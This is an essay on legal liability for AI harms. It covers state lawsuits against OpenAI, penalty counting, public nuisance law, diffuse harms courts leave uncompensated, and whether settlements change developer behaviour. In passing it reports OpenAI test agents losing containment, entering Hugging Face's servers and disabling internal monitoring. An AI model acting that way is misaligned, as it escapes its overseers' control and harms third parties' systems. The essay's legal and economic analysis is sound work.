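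Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and its Attorney General accuses him of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". A judgment against Altman would fall on someone who could have changed a risky decision, whereas the investors who bear a penalty on OpenAI may have known nothing about it. But Florida would have to prove that Altman himself took part in the conduct, which is harder than proving that the company did.

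Eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October, accusing it of rushed testing. All of them (Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states mostly object to what ChatGPT tells its users, but they also raise the danger from "cyberhacking agents", as Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) calls them. The eight suits were still pending when California filed its own.

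A separate coalition of 15 states has demanded information from OpenAI about the break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that the state has joined and contends that the models ran without adequate safeguards or oversight. If OpenAI answers vaguely, the states would have to use subpoenas or sue, and California's experience suggests that subpoenas do not always produce much.

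### How many violations?

A maximum of $2,500 sounds trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but the total depends on what the court counts.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each Hugging Face server on which the agents ran commands | 41 | $102,500 |
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent action that Hugging Face recovered | 17,600 | $44 million |
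| Each misled user, if there were ten million | 10 million | $25 billion |

These totals are for one defendant, and California has sued two. A $200,000 penalty would be less than the salary of one engineer hired to watch the tests, while a $25 billion penalty would be enough to change how any developer works.

Statutes seldom define what counts as a single violation, so judges choose a counting method that suits the case. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer who heard the false sales pitch, regardless of how many lies that customer heard.

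*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how judges count violations when a company deceives people on a large scale. California had accused the company of playing down the risks of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant that left some women in lasting pain. The trial judge counted 275,195 violations of the UCL and a companion law on false advertising, mostly by adding up deceptive brochures, instructions and other communications. He set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million.

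An appeals court accepted this method but removed the penalties for conversations with doctors, because the state had no evidence of what the company's staff had said in them. That left $302 million, which the court did not consider excessive for a company worth about $70 billion.

OpenAI has far more users than Johnson & Johnson had patients with mesh implants, but not every user would count as a violation. Most ChatGPT users have probably never read anything about OpenAI's test environments. Bonta would have to identify the misleading statements and reasonably estimate how widely they spread. If 50,000 people read a misleading blog post about testing, the maximum penalty would be $125 million.

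A New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully violated the state's Unfair Practices Act about 43.9 million times, or roughly 21 times for every resident, by misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, Meta would have owed about $219 billion, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. In October 2026, Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

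Meta had asked for a limit of $3.45 billion, while the state had asked for between $35 billion and $40 billion. Meta argued that a massive fine would violate state and federal constitutional bans on excessive fines, and that nobody had shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. It has signalled that it will appeal. The same summer, it paid $459 million to resolve cases brought by 46 other states and two territories. New Mexico's award is 54 times that sum, so it is hard to believe that both amounts reflect the harm.

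Under Mathew's method, the judge decides what penalty is proportionate, because the count produced a figure that nobody wanted to enforce. Polinsky and Shavell's rule would base the penalty on the harm. If the 80 losses of control did $10 million of damage to outsiders, and the state had an even chance of catching the company, the right penalty would be $20 million, or $250,000 per incident. That is a hundred times the UCL's maximum. Counting deceived readers could also bring the total to $20 million or far more, but any match would be a coincidence, because the number of people who read a blog post doesn't measure how much damage the agents did.

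### What makes something a public nuisance?

A public nuisance claim requires interference with a right that belongs to the whole community, such as the right to use a road or to breathe clean air. If a hundred households are burgled, each has lost something of its own, and most courts would say that adding up those losses does not create a public right.

The state then has to show that the defendant interfered with the right substantially and unreasonably, which in California means that the harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct. It must also prove that the conduct was a substantial cause of the harm. If it succeeds, the usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to end the nuisance or pay for ending it. Unlike damages, abatement money goes towards removing the danger, so past victims have to bring their own claims.

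Nuisance cases were traditionally about blocked roads, polluted rivers and noisy or dangerous uses of land. States and cities have since brought nuisance claims over consumer products, with mixed results.

Public nuisance law worked against makers of lead paint in California. Local governments sued in 2000, in a case that eventually covered ten cities and counties. They argued that the companies' predecessors had promoted lead paint for the inside of homes although they knew it could poison children. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible, even though they had long since lost control of the paint. The court said that ordinary selling or a failure to warn would not have been enough, but that the companies were liable because they had promoted a use they knew to be dangerous.

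The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the hazard. The appeals court limited the fund to homes built before 1951 because it found too little evidence that the companies' promotion had led people to use lead paint in later homes. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the case began.

Oklahoma's Supreme Court took the opposite view of opioids, although the state's nuisance statute is worded much like California's. In 2019, a trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards the state's addiction crisis because he found that its misleading marketing had helped to cause it. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021. It held that the state was complaining about a lawful product rather than an interference with a public right, and that the company had no control over the pills once it had sold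 them. The judges also worried that a manufacturer could remain liable forever for how people use its goods, and they thought the legislature should set policy on such problems.

Even California's broader version of the law has limits. That same month, an Orange County judge rejected a similar case against several opioid makers because the local governments had not shown how many harmful prescriptions resulted from false marketing and how many from doctors treating real pain.

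New Mexico has extended nuisance law to software in a child-safety case against Meta, separate from the privacy case. In March 2026, a jury awarded $375 million over claims that Meta had hidden what its apps did to children's mental health. In August, the judge ruled that the company was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*). That money is for treatment and prevention programmes (ABC News, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*). The judge also told Meta to get better at finding users under 13 and to remove their accounts (Open Magazine, 2026, *A US Judge Just Called Meta a 'Public Nuisance.'*).

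The order is closer to *ConAgra* than to the Oklahoma case, but it is a trial judge's decision and other states' courts can ignore it. It also cost Meta little. The two awards total $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at about $60 billion.

### Is unsafe testing a nuisance?

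Bonta will probably find it hardest to identify a public right. He argues that any product or service that depends on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk when a developer loses control of its agents. OpenAI can answer that Hugging Face's servers belong to Hugging Face, and that a break-in there is a private wrong even if other companies suffer break-ins too.

The state has a better argument if it focuses on the danger. Storing explosives in the middle of a town is a classic public nuisance even if nothing has blown up, because everyone nearby has to live with the risk. If unsafe testing exposes ten million organisations to a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a break-in that costs $500,000, the expected cost to each is 50 cents a year. Nobody would sue over that amount, but the total is $5 million a year. Bonta makes a related point, close to the economist's definition of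 an externality, when he says that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

Whether the interference is unreasonable depends on which choice the court examines. Testing a model's hacking ability is useful because a developer must know what its model can do before it can prepare anyone for it. A court asked to ban such tests would have to weigh all of that value. But Bonta objects to how OpenAI ran them. If better isolation and monitoring cost $1 million a year and removed most of the $5 million risk, continuing without them would be unreasonable, however valuable the tests are.

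Cause is much easier to show here than in the opioid cases, because OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers and no doctor, patient or dealer stood between it and the damage. The Oklahoma court's objection about control has little force for the same reason. A nuisance claim over ChatGPT's conversations, such as Florida's, is closer to the opioid cases, because the company offers a product to the public and the harm depends on what millions of users do with it. Such a claim also overlaps with product liability, which already gives an injured user a claim.

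Finally, to get an abatement order, Bonta would have to prove that the danger continues. Lead paint stays on the wall until somebody removes it, but the agents have left Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI will say that it has already strengthened its safeguards. The 80 losses of control help Bonta's case. So does OpenAI's report that its agents had managed to disable monitoring inside the company, which Boone says Bonta cites. A judge who agreed with him could, for instance, require OpenAI to cut its tests off from the internet or let an outside monitor inspect them.

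An order like that would directly reduce the risk to outsiders, without anyone having to put a dollar value on that risk. Hugging Face would still have to pay for its own clean-up.

### Regulation by lawsuit

State enforcement overcomes several obstacles that defeat private claims. An attorney general can act for people who have each lost too little to sue, or who do not know that an agent has been in their systems, and can demand documents before filing a case. A penalty does not depend on physical damage, so the rule against compensating pure economic loss does not apply to it. An attorney general can also sue before a danger has caused its worst harm, whereas a negligence plaintiff has to wait for an injury.

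The objection to these suits is that they let courts make policy that legislatures have not adopted. "Unfair" and "unreasonable" are vague, and a company may learn what they require only when a judge penalizes it for something it has already done. The attorney general who chooses the target is usually an elected politician. A judge in San Francisco who decides how OpenAI must isolate its agents would be setting a rule for tests that affect people in every state, after hearing evidence from only two parties.

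Some of the demands in the eight states' suits would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). There is no accepted method for demonstrating this, so a judge who granted these demands would in practice be deciding whether a whole line of research may continue, which is a question for a legislature.

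California has a reasonable answer for its narrower case. Its legislature wrote the UCL broadly so that companies could not escape it by inventing new kinds of misconduct, and the legislature can amend the law if judges go too far. A court that orders OpenAI to keep its agents off other people's servers is enforcing an existing boundary.

OpenAI could point out that the legislature dealt with the subject in the 2026 transparency law and chose to require published safety plans without prescribing how to run a test. But under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a statute protects a defendant from the UCL's ban on unfair conduct only if the statute permits the conduct or bars the claim, and a law that merely fails to forbid careless testing does neither.

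The objection applies more strongly to settlements, because no judge has to find that the company broke the law. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle with 48 states over teenagers' use of social media. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* that it will also introduce default time limits and disable features such as "like" counts. Meta will pay the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. The states and one company have thus written terms for an industry, and the states will receive more money if the other companies accept them.

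## Which costs to society does no existing claim cover?

California can sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in because one company ran the tests and its agents entered another company's servers. Many losses from AI can't be traced to an event like this. A graduate who can't find a first job, or a household that pays a few dollars more each month for electricity, can't point to one company's wrongful act. Several rules, most of them older than AI, keep losses like these out of court.

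### The rules that shut out diffuse harm

A plaintiff in an American federal court needs standing. The leading recent decision on standing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, sold a service that compared people's names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. A car dealer refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

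TransUnion had false alerts in its files on 8,185 people, but the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them could recover damages for the alerts, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to other businesses. No business had seen the alerts on the other 6,332. As an example, the Court said that a landowner in Maine may sue a factory that pollutes her land, but an unharmed person in Hawaii may not, even if Congress passes a law that lets her. The vote was 5–4 (Howe, *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*). Justice Thomas argued in dissent that courts had long let people sue over a violation of their private rights.

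A small loss can still be concrete, so someone who overpays a dollar for electricity passes this test. Standing is a bigger obstacle for harms that nobody suffers individually, such as falling trust in news, and for harms that have not happened yet. The law firm BCLP's summary, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), quotes the Court's finding that the 6,332 class members had not shown "that the risk of future harm materialized". People in imminent danger can ask a federal court for an injunction, but they usually cannot collect damages for the risk itself. State courts set their own standing rules, and some are less strict.

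The rule against recovering pure economic loss bars claims by people who have plainly lost money, such as the businesses that lost customers because of the Southern California gas leak. About 50,000 other people sued over personal and property damage from the leak, according to Courthouse News, and the utility later agreed to pay residents up to $1.8 billion. The businesses argued that the company should bear the full cost of its alleged negligence, as Justice Cuéllar records in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, and this is also the economist's argument. The court would have allowed their claim if they had a "special relationship" with the utility, but people harmed by a stranger's AI system rarely have one. Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court caps gas company's liability for Aliso Canyon leak* (2019) notes that the court called its own rule merely the "least-worst".

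Courts sometimes deny a duty of care even to people who were physically injured. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a 77-year-old tenant was injured when he fell on his building's dark stairs during New York's 1977 blackout. Another court had already found the electricity company grossly negligent, but New York's highest court dismissed his claim against it. His landlord, not he, was the company's customer for the stairs, and letting everyone in the city sue could have ruined the company. An AI developer whose agent knocked out a city's power might make the same argument, but it would be weaker because the developer would have caused the damage rather than failed to supply a service.

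It is harder to prove who caused a harm when many companies contribute to it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the daughters of women who had taken the drug DES could not tell whose pills had injured them, because many manufacturers had used the same formula. California's Supreme Court let them collect from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. If courts applied this rule to scams that criminals write with chatbots, a careful developer with 30 per cent of the market would pay six times as much as a careless one with 5 per cent. Unlike the interchangeable DES pills, chatbots differ in how often they refuse to help a fraudster. Most courts have also declined to extend *Sindell* much beyond DES.

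Like the operator of one crawler among ten, a developer can also argue that the harm would have happened anyway, because the fraudster would have used another model if the developer's had refused.

### What a class action can repair

A class action lets one person sue on behalf of many people whose losses are each too small to justify a separate lawsuit. It works best when they have all suffered the same recognised wrong and can be identified from records, as with the authors whose books Anthropic downloaded.

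*Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing* (Inside Class Actions, 2021) explains, however, that since *TransUnion* every member of a federal class needs standing to recover damages. The members' claims must also have enough in common. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement that might have covered millions of people exposed to asbestos, because they had been exposed to different products in different ways and some were not yet ill. Victims of AI-written fraud differ at least as much. Each would have to show what message they received, which model wrote it and why they believed it.

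Companies often make customers agree to settle disputes individually in private arbitration, and American courts have generally enforced such terms since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). People who have never used the chatbot haven't agreed to these terms, so the terms don't stop them from bringing a class action. But a class action only combines claims that people already have, so people who can't recover lost commissions individually can't recover them together either.

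### Where each harm falls short

The table applies the four requirements for a successful claim to the main diffuse harms, and classifies each as an economist would.

| Harm | Protected right? | Plaintiff able to sue? | Cause provable? | Remedy as large as the harm? | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs and wages | No | No | Rarely | No | Mostly through prices |
| Creative markets flooded without provable copying | No | No | Rarely | No | Mostly through prices |
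| Fraud | Yes | Yes, if the loss is large | Rarely, against a developer | Rarely | Real |
| Lost trust in recordings and text | No | No | No | No | Real, hard to measure |
| Higher electricity bills | Rarely | Mainly regulators | Partly | Depends on the regulator | Mixed |
| Pollution near data centres | Yes | Yes | Easier for emissions than for an illness | Partly | Real |
| Extra security spending | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | No | Real |
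| Pressure on rivals to race | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Catastrophe | Yes | Yes, if courts still work | Perhaps | No | Real |

### Jobs and creative work

Suppose a translator charges $100 for a job and could earn $60 in the same hours doing something else. A model does the job for $5, which is what it costs to run. Her client gains $95 and she loses $40, so together they are $55 better off. But if she can find no other work, she loses the full $100, and together they are $5 worse off. Unemployment can therefore turn a loss through prices into a net loss to society. It also costs taxpayers money, since the state pays benefits and collects less tax.

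The evidence from 2025 on how often this happens is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, studied American payroll records. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to employment of young workers in other occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in Denmark and found that chatbots had almost no effect on average earnings or hours. Both findings can be right, because a fall in entry-level hiring barely changes these averages. Both studies also covered much weaker models than those of late 2026.

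American law gives workers who lose their jobs to AI no claim against its developer. An employer can generally dismiss staff because a machine is cheaper, and nobody owes wages to a competitor's workers.

Musicians and writers who cannot prove copying face the same kind of competition, though a court might consider market dilution when it judges fair use. The music-streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that it received about 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, a third of all its new music. These songs drew only about 0.5 per cent of plays, so few real listeners had switched to them.

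Deezer also judged up to 70 per cent of those plays fraudulent, meaning that programs had played the songs to collect royalties. Unlike competition, this takes money from musicians without giving listeners anything. Streaming services usually divide a fixed pool of money by plays. If musicians share $1 million for 100 million real plays and a fraudster adds five million fake ones, he takes about $48,000 from them. The service can sue him, but no one has an established claim against the developer of the song generator merely because it made songs cheap to produce. An editor also cannot recover compensation for the hours she spends sorting through machine-written stories.

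### Fraud, trust and the cost of defence

In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid fraudsters about $25 million after they faked his colleagues on a video call. Nobody knows how much AI fraud there is. Americans told the FBI they lost $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, but that total does not separate out the cases that involved AI.

Fraud is already illegal, but whoever is responsible can be hard to find and sue. Tucker (2023), in *Applying Torts to Juridical Persons*, observes that technologies such as generative AI make it cheaper to injure people without making trials any cheaper. He cites payment cards as a case where legislation helped. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and related rules put most of the loss from stolen cards on banks and merchants, who then built automatic systems to detect fraud. But the Act generally doesn't cover payments that victims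 are tricked into making themselves, and cloned voices are well suited to that kind of deception. Because the Act moves the cost to banks, it also gives AI developers no reason to prevent the fraud.

People who lose no money may still be worse off if they can no longer believe what they see. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing a true scandal as misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, the lie won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when they had watched a video of it. The experiments predate cheap, convincing fake video, so real video may now do less to counter the lie. A politician depicted in a fake can sue for defamation. Voters who cannot tell which recordings are real have no claim, because each has suffered only the same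 harm as everyone else.

Companies pay for the same uncertainty when they buy more protection. The research firm Gartner estimated worldwide spending on information security at $193 billion in 2024 and forecast $213 billion for 2025. AI accounts for an unknown part of that growth. Some of the extra money goes to defending against attacks like the one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, when it said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations.

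This spending is a real cost because it uses up engineers' time, but a company has trouble recovering money it spends to avoid an attack. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and human-rights groups had paid for trips abroad because they feared the government was listening to their calls. The Supreme Court held that people cannot create standing to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, so the net cost could be smaller than the extra spending.

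### Power bills and pollution

PJM runs the electricity grid for about 65 million people between New Jersey and Illinois. It pays power stations to be available at busy times. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centres, including planned ones, added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year from June 2025, bringing the total to $14.7 billion. The increase is about $140 for each person the grid serves, though businesses pay part of it, and many of the data centres do work other than AI.

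Most of that $9.3 billion is a loss through prices. When data centres bid for scarce power, households pay more and the owners of power stations receive more. But if a utility builds a $500 million power line for one data centre and recovers the money from all its customers, the line uses up steel and labour that the data centre's owner has not paid for.

Customers can seldom sue over either cost, because American courts usually refuse to award damages for rates that a regulator has approved. But the regulator can divide the cost differently when it sets those rates. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a rule requiring new data centres served by one large utility to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they have said they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

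In June 2025, lawyers for the civil-rights group NAACP told Elon Musk's company xAI that they intended to sue it under the Clean Air Act, alleging that it had run gas turbines in Memphis without the necessary permits. The Act lets "any person" enforce emission limits, but the penalties go to the government. A neighbour with asthma who wants compensation has to show that the turbines caused or worsened it, in a city with many other sources of air pollution. *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by Shaolei Ren and colleagues, estimated that air pollution from powering and building American data centres could do more than $20 billion of damage to health each year by about 2030. The damage would fall on people across many states, most of whom would never connect an illness with a data centre.

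### What courts have done with climate change

Climate change is the closest test of how courts handle a harm that many companies cause and almost everyone suffers. In 2004, eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued four private power companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. The five produced about 10 per cent of human carbon dioxide emissions in the United States, but only 2.5 per cent worldwide. The plaintiffs called these emissions a public nuisance and asked a federal judge to cap each defendant's emissions and lower the cap every year.

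The plaintiffs lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Electric Power Co., Inc., et al. v. Connecticut et al* (2011). The eight justices who took part split evenly on standing, which let the case continue. They then agreed that the Clean Air Act ruled out a nuisance claim under federal judge-made law, because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency the decision whether to limit emissions. This held even if the agency never set a limit. Justice Ginsburg added that an agency is better equipped than a judge to weigh environmental benefits against energy needs, because it can commission studies and invite public comment, while a judge has only the evidence the parties present.

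The Court left open whether plaintiffs could sue under state law, and many have since tried. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor in 2018 over the cost of protecting residents from heat, fire and floods. The parties spent five years disputing whether the case belonged in federal or state court, according to Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies' Appeal* (2026). Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in May 2025. The National Constitution Center's *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term* quotes that court's view that the suit concerned deception and fuel production, and did not directly try to regulate emissions.

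The US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026. It is considering whether federal law bars state claims over global emissions, and whether it can hear the case before a trial. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reports that Justice Kavanaugh cited a "wall of precedent" against state suits over air and water pollution, while Justice Kagan compared the case to those against tobacco and opioid companies. Justice Alito has withdrawn from the case, which will go back to Colorado if the other eight justices split evenly. The Court had not ruled when Resilience's *U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether climate suits can go forward* (2026) appeared on 26 October. Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority* expects a decision before July 2027, and more than 30 similar cases may depend on it.

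The 2011 ruling gives AI developers little help, because it relied on a statute that put an agency in charge of the pollutant, and Congress has given no agency similar charge of AI models. The Boulder decision could matter more. Boulder's lawyer told the justices that Colorado law would surely apply if somebody in California released a computer virus that did mass damage in Colorado. A ruling for the oil companies would not affect such a claim if it concerned only air and water, but it would threaten many suits against AI developers if it stopped states from applying their tort law to worldwide conduct in general.

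Even if Boulder wins, it will have needed more than eight years to establish that it may try to prove its case. It would then have to show how much of its spending resulted from these companies' conduct. A city that sued AI developers over disinformation would have a harder task, because disinformation is harder to measure than carbon dioxide.

### Racing, catastrophe and companies that cannot pay

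Gabriel Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, but he acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) that it cannot cover every harm. In his example, a leading developer publishes details of how it trained a model. Weaker competitors use them to catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. If one of the leaders later causes an accident, the victims can sue that company, but Weil thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to make the developer that published the details pay for speeding everybody up.

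Developers react to each other's safety standards. OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety policy that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Economists would dispute how much of this pressure counts as a harm, because competition also brings customers better products sooner. If every developer had to pay in full for its own accidents, each would gain less by skimping on safety to keep up, so racing is most harmful where the other gaps in liability are widest.

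Developers do less safety research than would be worthwhile for society as a whole, because they cannot easily stop others from using what they discover. Liability does not reward a company for helping its competitors make their models safer, so Weil suggests prizes or subsidies instead. He also expects liability to have little effect on governments, which are often immune from suit and respond more to politics than to costs. Foreign developers may have no assets that a court can seize in the country where the harm occurs.

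The remaining gap he identifies is harm too large for any company to pay for. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13.7 million. At that value, an accident that killed a million people would do $13.7 trillion of harm, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay about 7 per cent of it. Suppose the yearly chance of such an accident is one in 1,000, and a safeguard costing $3 billion a year would remove it. The safeguard would prevent an expected $13.7 billion of harm a year, well above its cost. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion a year, and it saves money by going without the safeguard.

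Being judgment-proof also removes the incentive to make a possible accident less severe. Once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, it pays no more if ten million people die than if one million do. Small developers reach that limit with much less damage, and an individual who modifies a freely available model may own too little to cover even the victims' legal fees.

Potential victims could not easily sue in advance either, because a federal court would require an imminent danger, and a yearly risk of one in 1,000 is hard to present as imminent. Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that come close to catastrophe, but he concedes that this fails if no such accident happens first. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, adds that a catastrophe that crossed borders would exceed what any single state could regulate or compensate.

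### Are some of the gaps deliberate?

Some scholars think that leaving some harm uncompensated can be good policy. In *Positive Externalities and the Economics of Proximate Cause* (2017), the law professors Israel Gilead and Michael Green argue that courts have reason to limit liability for remote harms because the people who carry out an activity aren't paid for its remote benefits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the total value of their innovations, with the rest going to others.

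Suppose a developer makes $5 million profit from a model that finds new uses for old drugs. It publishes the results, which save $20 million for hospitals that never paid for them, but the model also does $8 million of diffuse harm. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $3 million and withdraw the model. Society would lose a net benefit of $17 million.

Weil thinks developers and their customers capture most of AI's benefits, while outsiders bear most of the risk. Much of the value that Nordhaus counted goes to customers, who pay less than a product is worth to them. They could pay somewhat more and still be better off, so their gains are a poor reason to let a developer ignore the harm it does to others. The argument from unpaid benefits is stronger for a model that makes medical discoveries than for a companion chatbot.

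Exempting the developer from liability is also a clumsy way to reward it. An exempt developer won't spend $1 million on a safeguard that would prevent $6 million of harm from the drug model. A grant for publishing the results, combined with liability for the harm, would keep the model available and make the safeguard worth buying.

The objection that courts are poor at setting social policy is stronger, especially for losses caused by changes in prices. A jury that made developers pay every displaced translator would be taxing a technology on the evidence of one trial, without weighing what readers had gained. Legislatures can help displaced workers in other ways. From 1962, the United States paid for retraining and income support for workers who lost their jobs to imports, without making the importers liable, although the programme began to wind down in 2022.

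Ginsburg's argument about expert agencies is less persuasive for most of the harms in the table. She was comparing a judge with a regulator that Congress had already chosen, but no regulator is responsible for making the developer pay for these harms. That does not prove that Congress considered the matter and decided against it. People who each lose a few dollars are as unlikely to lobby for a regulator as they are to sue, while a handful of AI companies have a great deal of money at stake.

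## Do lawsuits and settlements change what AI companies do?

A successful claim prevents future harm only if the company that pays, or other companies watching it, change their conduct. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI developers do this. Many have changed their conduct after a lawsuit, but usually while regulators, reporters and customers were also pressing them to.

### How much is $1.5 billion to Anthropic?

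Anthropic's settlement over pirated books is probably the largest payment so far in an AI case. The company went public in November 2026, so readers can now compare the settlement with its finances.

| Anthropic's finances | Amount | $1.5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | 125% |
| Revenue, all of 2025 | $4.6 billion | 33% |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of 2025 | $20.3 billion | 7% |
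| Valuation, September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.8% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | 9% |
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | 0.1% |

When Anthropic settled, it agreed to pay more than its revenue for the previous half-year. A year later, it was taking in that much every eight days and had not yet paid the last instalment. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the half-year revenue, and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives the full-year revenue and cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the figures for the 2026 quarter, and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the latest valuation.

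Other payouts have ranged from minor to severe for the companies involved. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion for using facial recognition on people's photos without consent, about 1 per cent of its 2023 revenue. Clearview AI, which built a face-search tool from billions of photos it copied from the web, could not afford a large cash settlement. In March 2025, a judge approved a deal that gave the people in the photos a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at its latest valuation. The victims now gain if Clearview sells more face searches, so the deal seems poorly suited to discouraging the practice.

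A payout can deter a company that can easily afford it. In the earlier example, a $1 million safeguard saved the developer $1.5 million in expected damages, which makes it a good purchase even for a company worth a trillion dollars. A payout fails to deter when it is smaller than the harm, adjusted for the chance that the company escapes paying, or when the company gained more from breaking the law than it paid.

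The second condition could be a problem even with a settlement of $1.5 billion. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, which implies a profit of about $1.85 billion. If downloading pirated books instead of buying them put the company three months ahead, and the lead lasted, that alone could have been worth more than the settlement. Nobody knows whether the company gained such a lead. But in a market growing this fast, a company can rationally break the law to save time and pay later out of much larger revenues.

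A one-off payment for past conduct doesn't make the next training run more expensive. The settlement discourages piracy, but it gives developers no reason to train on fewer purchased books or to stop their models from flooding the market with imitations.

### Licences after the copyright suits

OpenAI signed a licensing deal with the Associated Press in July 2023 and another with the German publisher Axel Springer that December, two weeks before the *New York Times* sued. In May 2024 it signed one with News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The *Times* suit came too late to explain the first two deals, but authors had already sued OpenAI by the middle of 2023, so fear of litigation may have played a part in all three. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pay, since a chatbot that answers questions about today's news needs a steady supply of new articles, which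 an old scrape of the web cannot provide.

The music cases are better evidence because the settlements changed the products. The major record companies sued two song generators, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. When Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made, and the two companies announced a licensed service for 2026. Suno settled with Warner a month later and agreed to replace its models with licensed ones. The lawsuits are the most plausible explanation for these changes, because no regulator had ordered them and customers had not asked for them. Many Udio customers were furious about losing downloads.

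The threat of a lawsuit can be enough to change what an AI company does. Judge Alsup's 2025 ruling describes how Anthropic became wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons, though it kept the files. In February 2024, it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find a lawful supply of books, and it went on to buy and scan printed ones. Authors did not sue Anthropic until that August, but others had sued OpenAI and Meta in 2023. Evidence of a company's motive, as well as the timing, is rare, and it exists here only because the lawsuit forced Anthropic to hand over its documents.

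### Age limits after the chatbot deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, and the company announced new protections for minors the same day. It did not take the more drastic step of banning under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters until October 2025. By then more families had sued, the FTC had demanded information about its chatbot, California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators had just introduced a bill to keep minors off them. In announcing the ban, the company mentioned recent news reports and questions from regulators. The ban also cost the company fairly little, since minors reportedly made up less than a tenth of its users.

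OpenAI moved faster. It promised parental controls on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued on 26 August, and made them available by the end of September. The FTC's demand to OpenAI came on 11 September, too late to explain the promise. Publicity can explain it, because the lawsuit put the boy's conversations with ChatGPT on front pages around the world. But it may not make sense to separate the effect of the publicity from that of the lawsuit, since few of those messages would have become public without a court complaint. Plaintiffs can influence a company partly by bringing such messages to its customers' attention.

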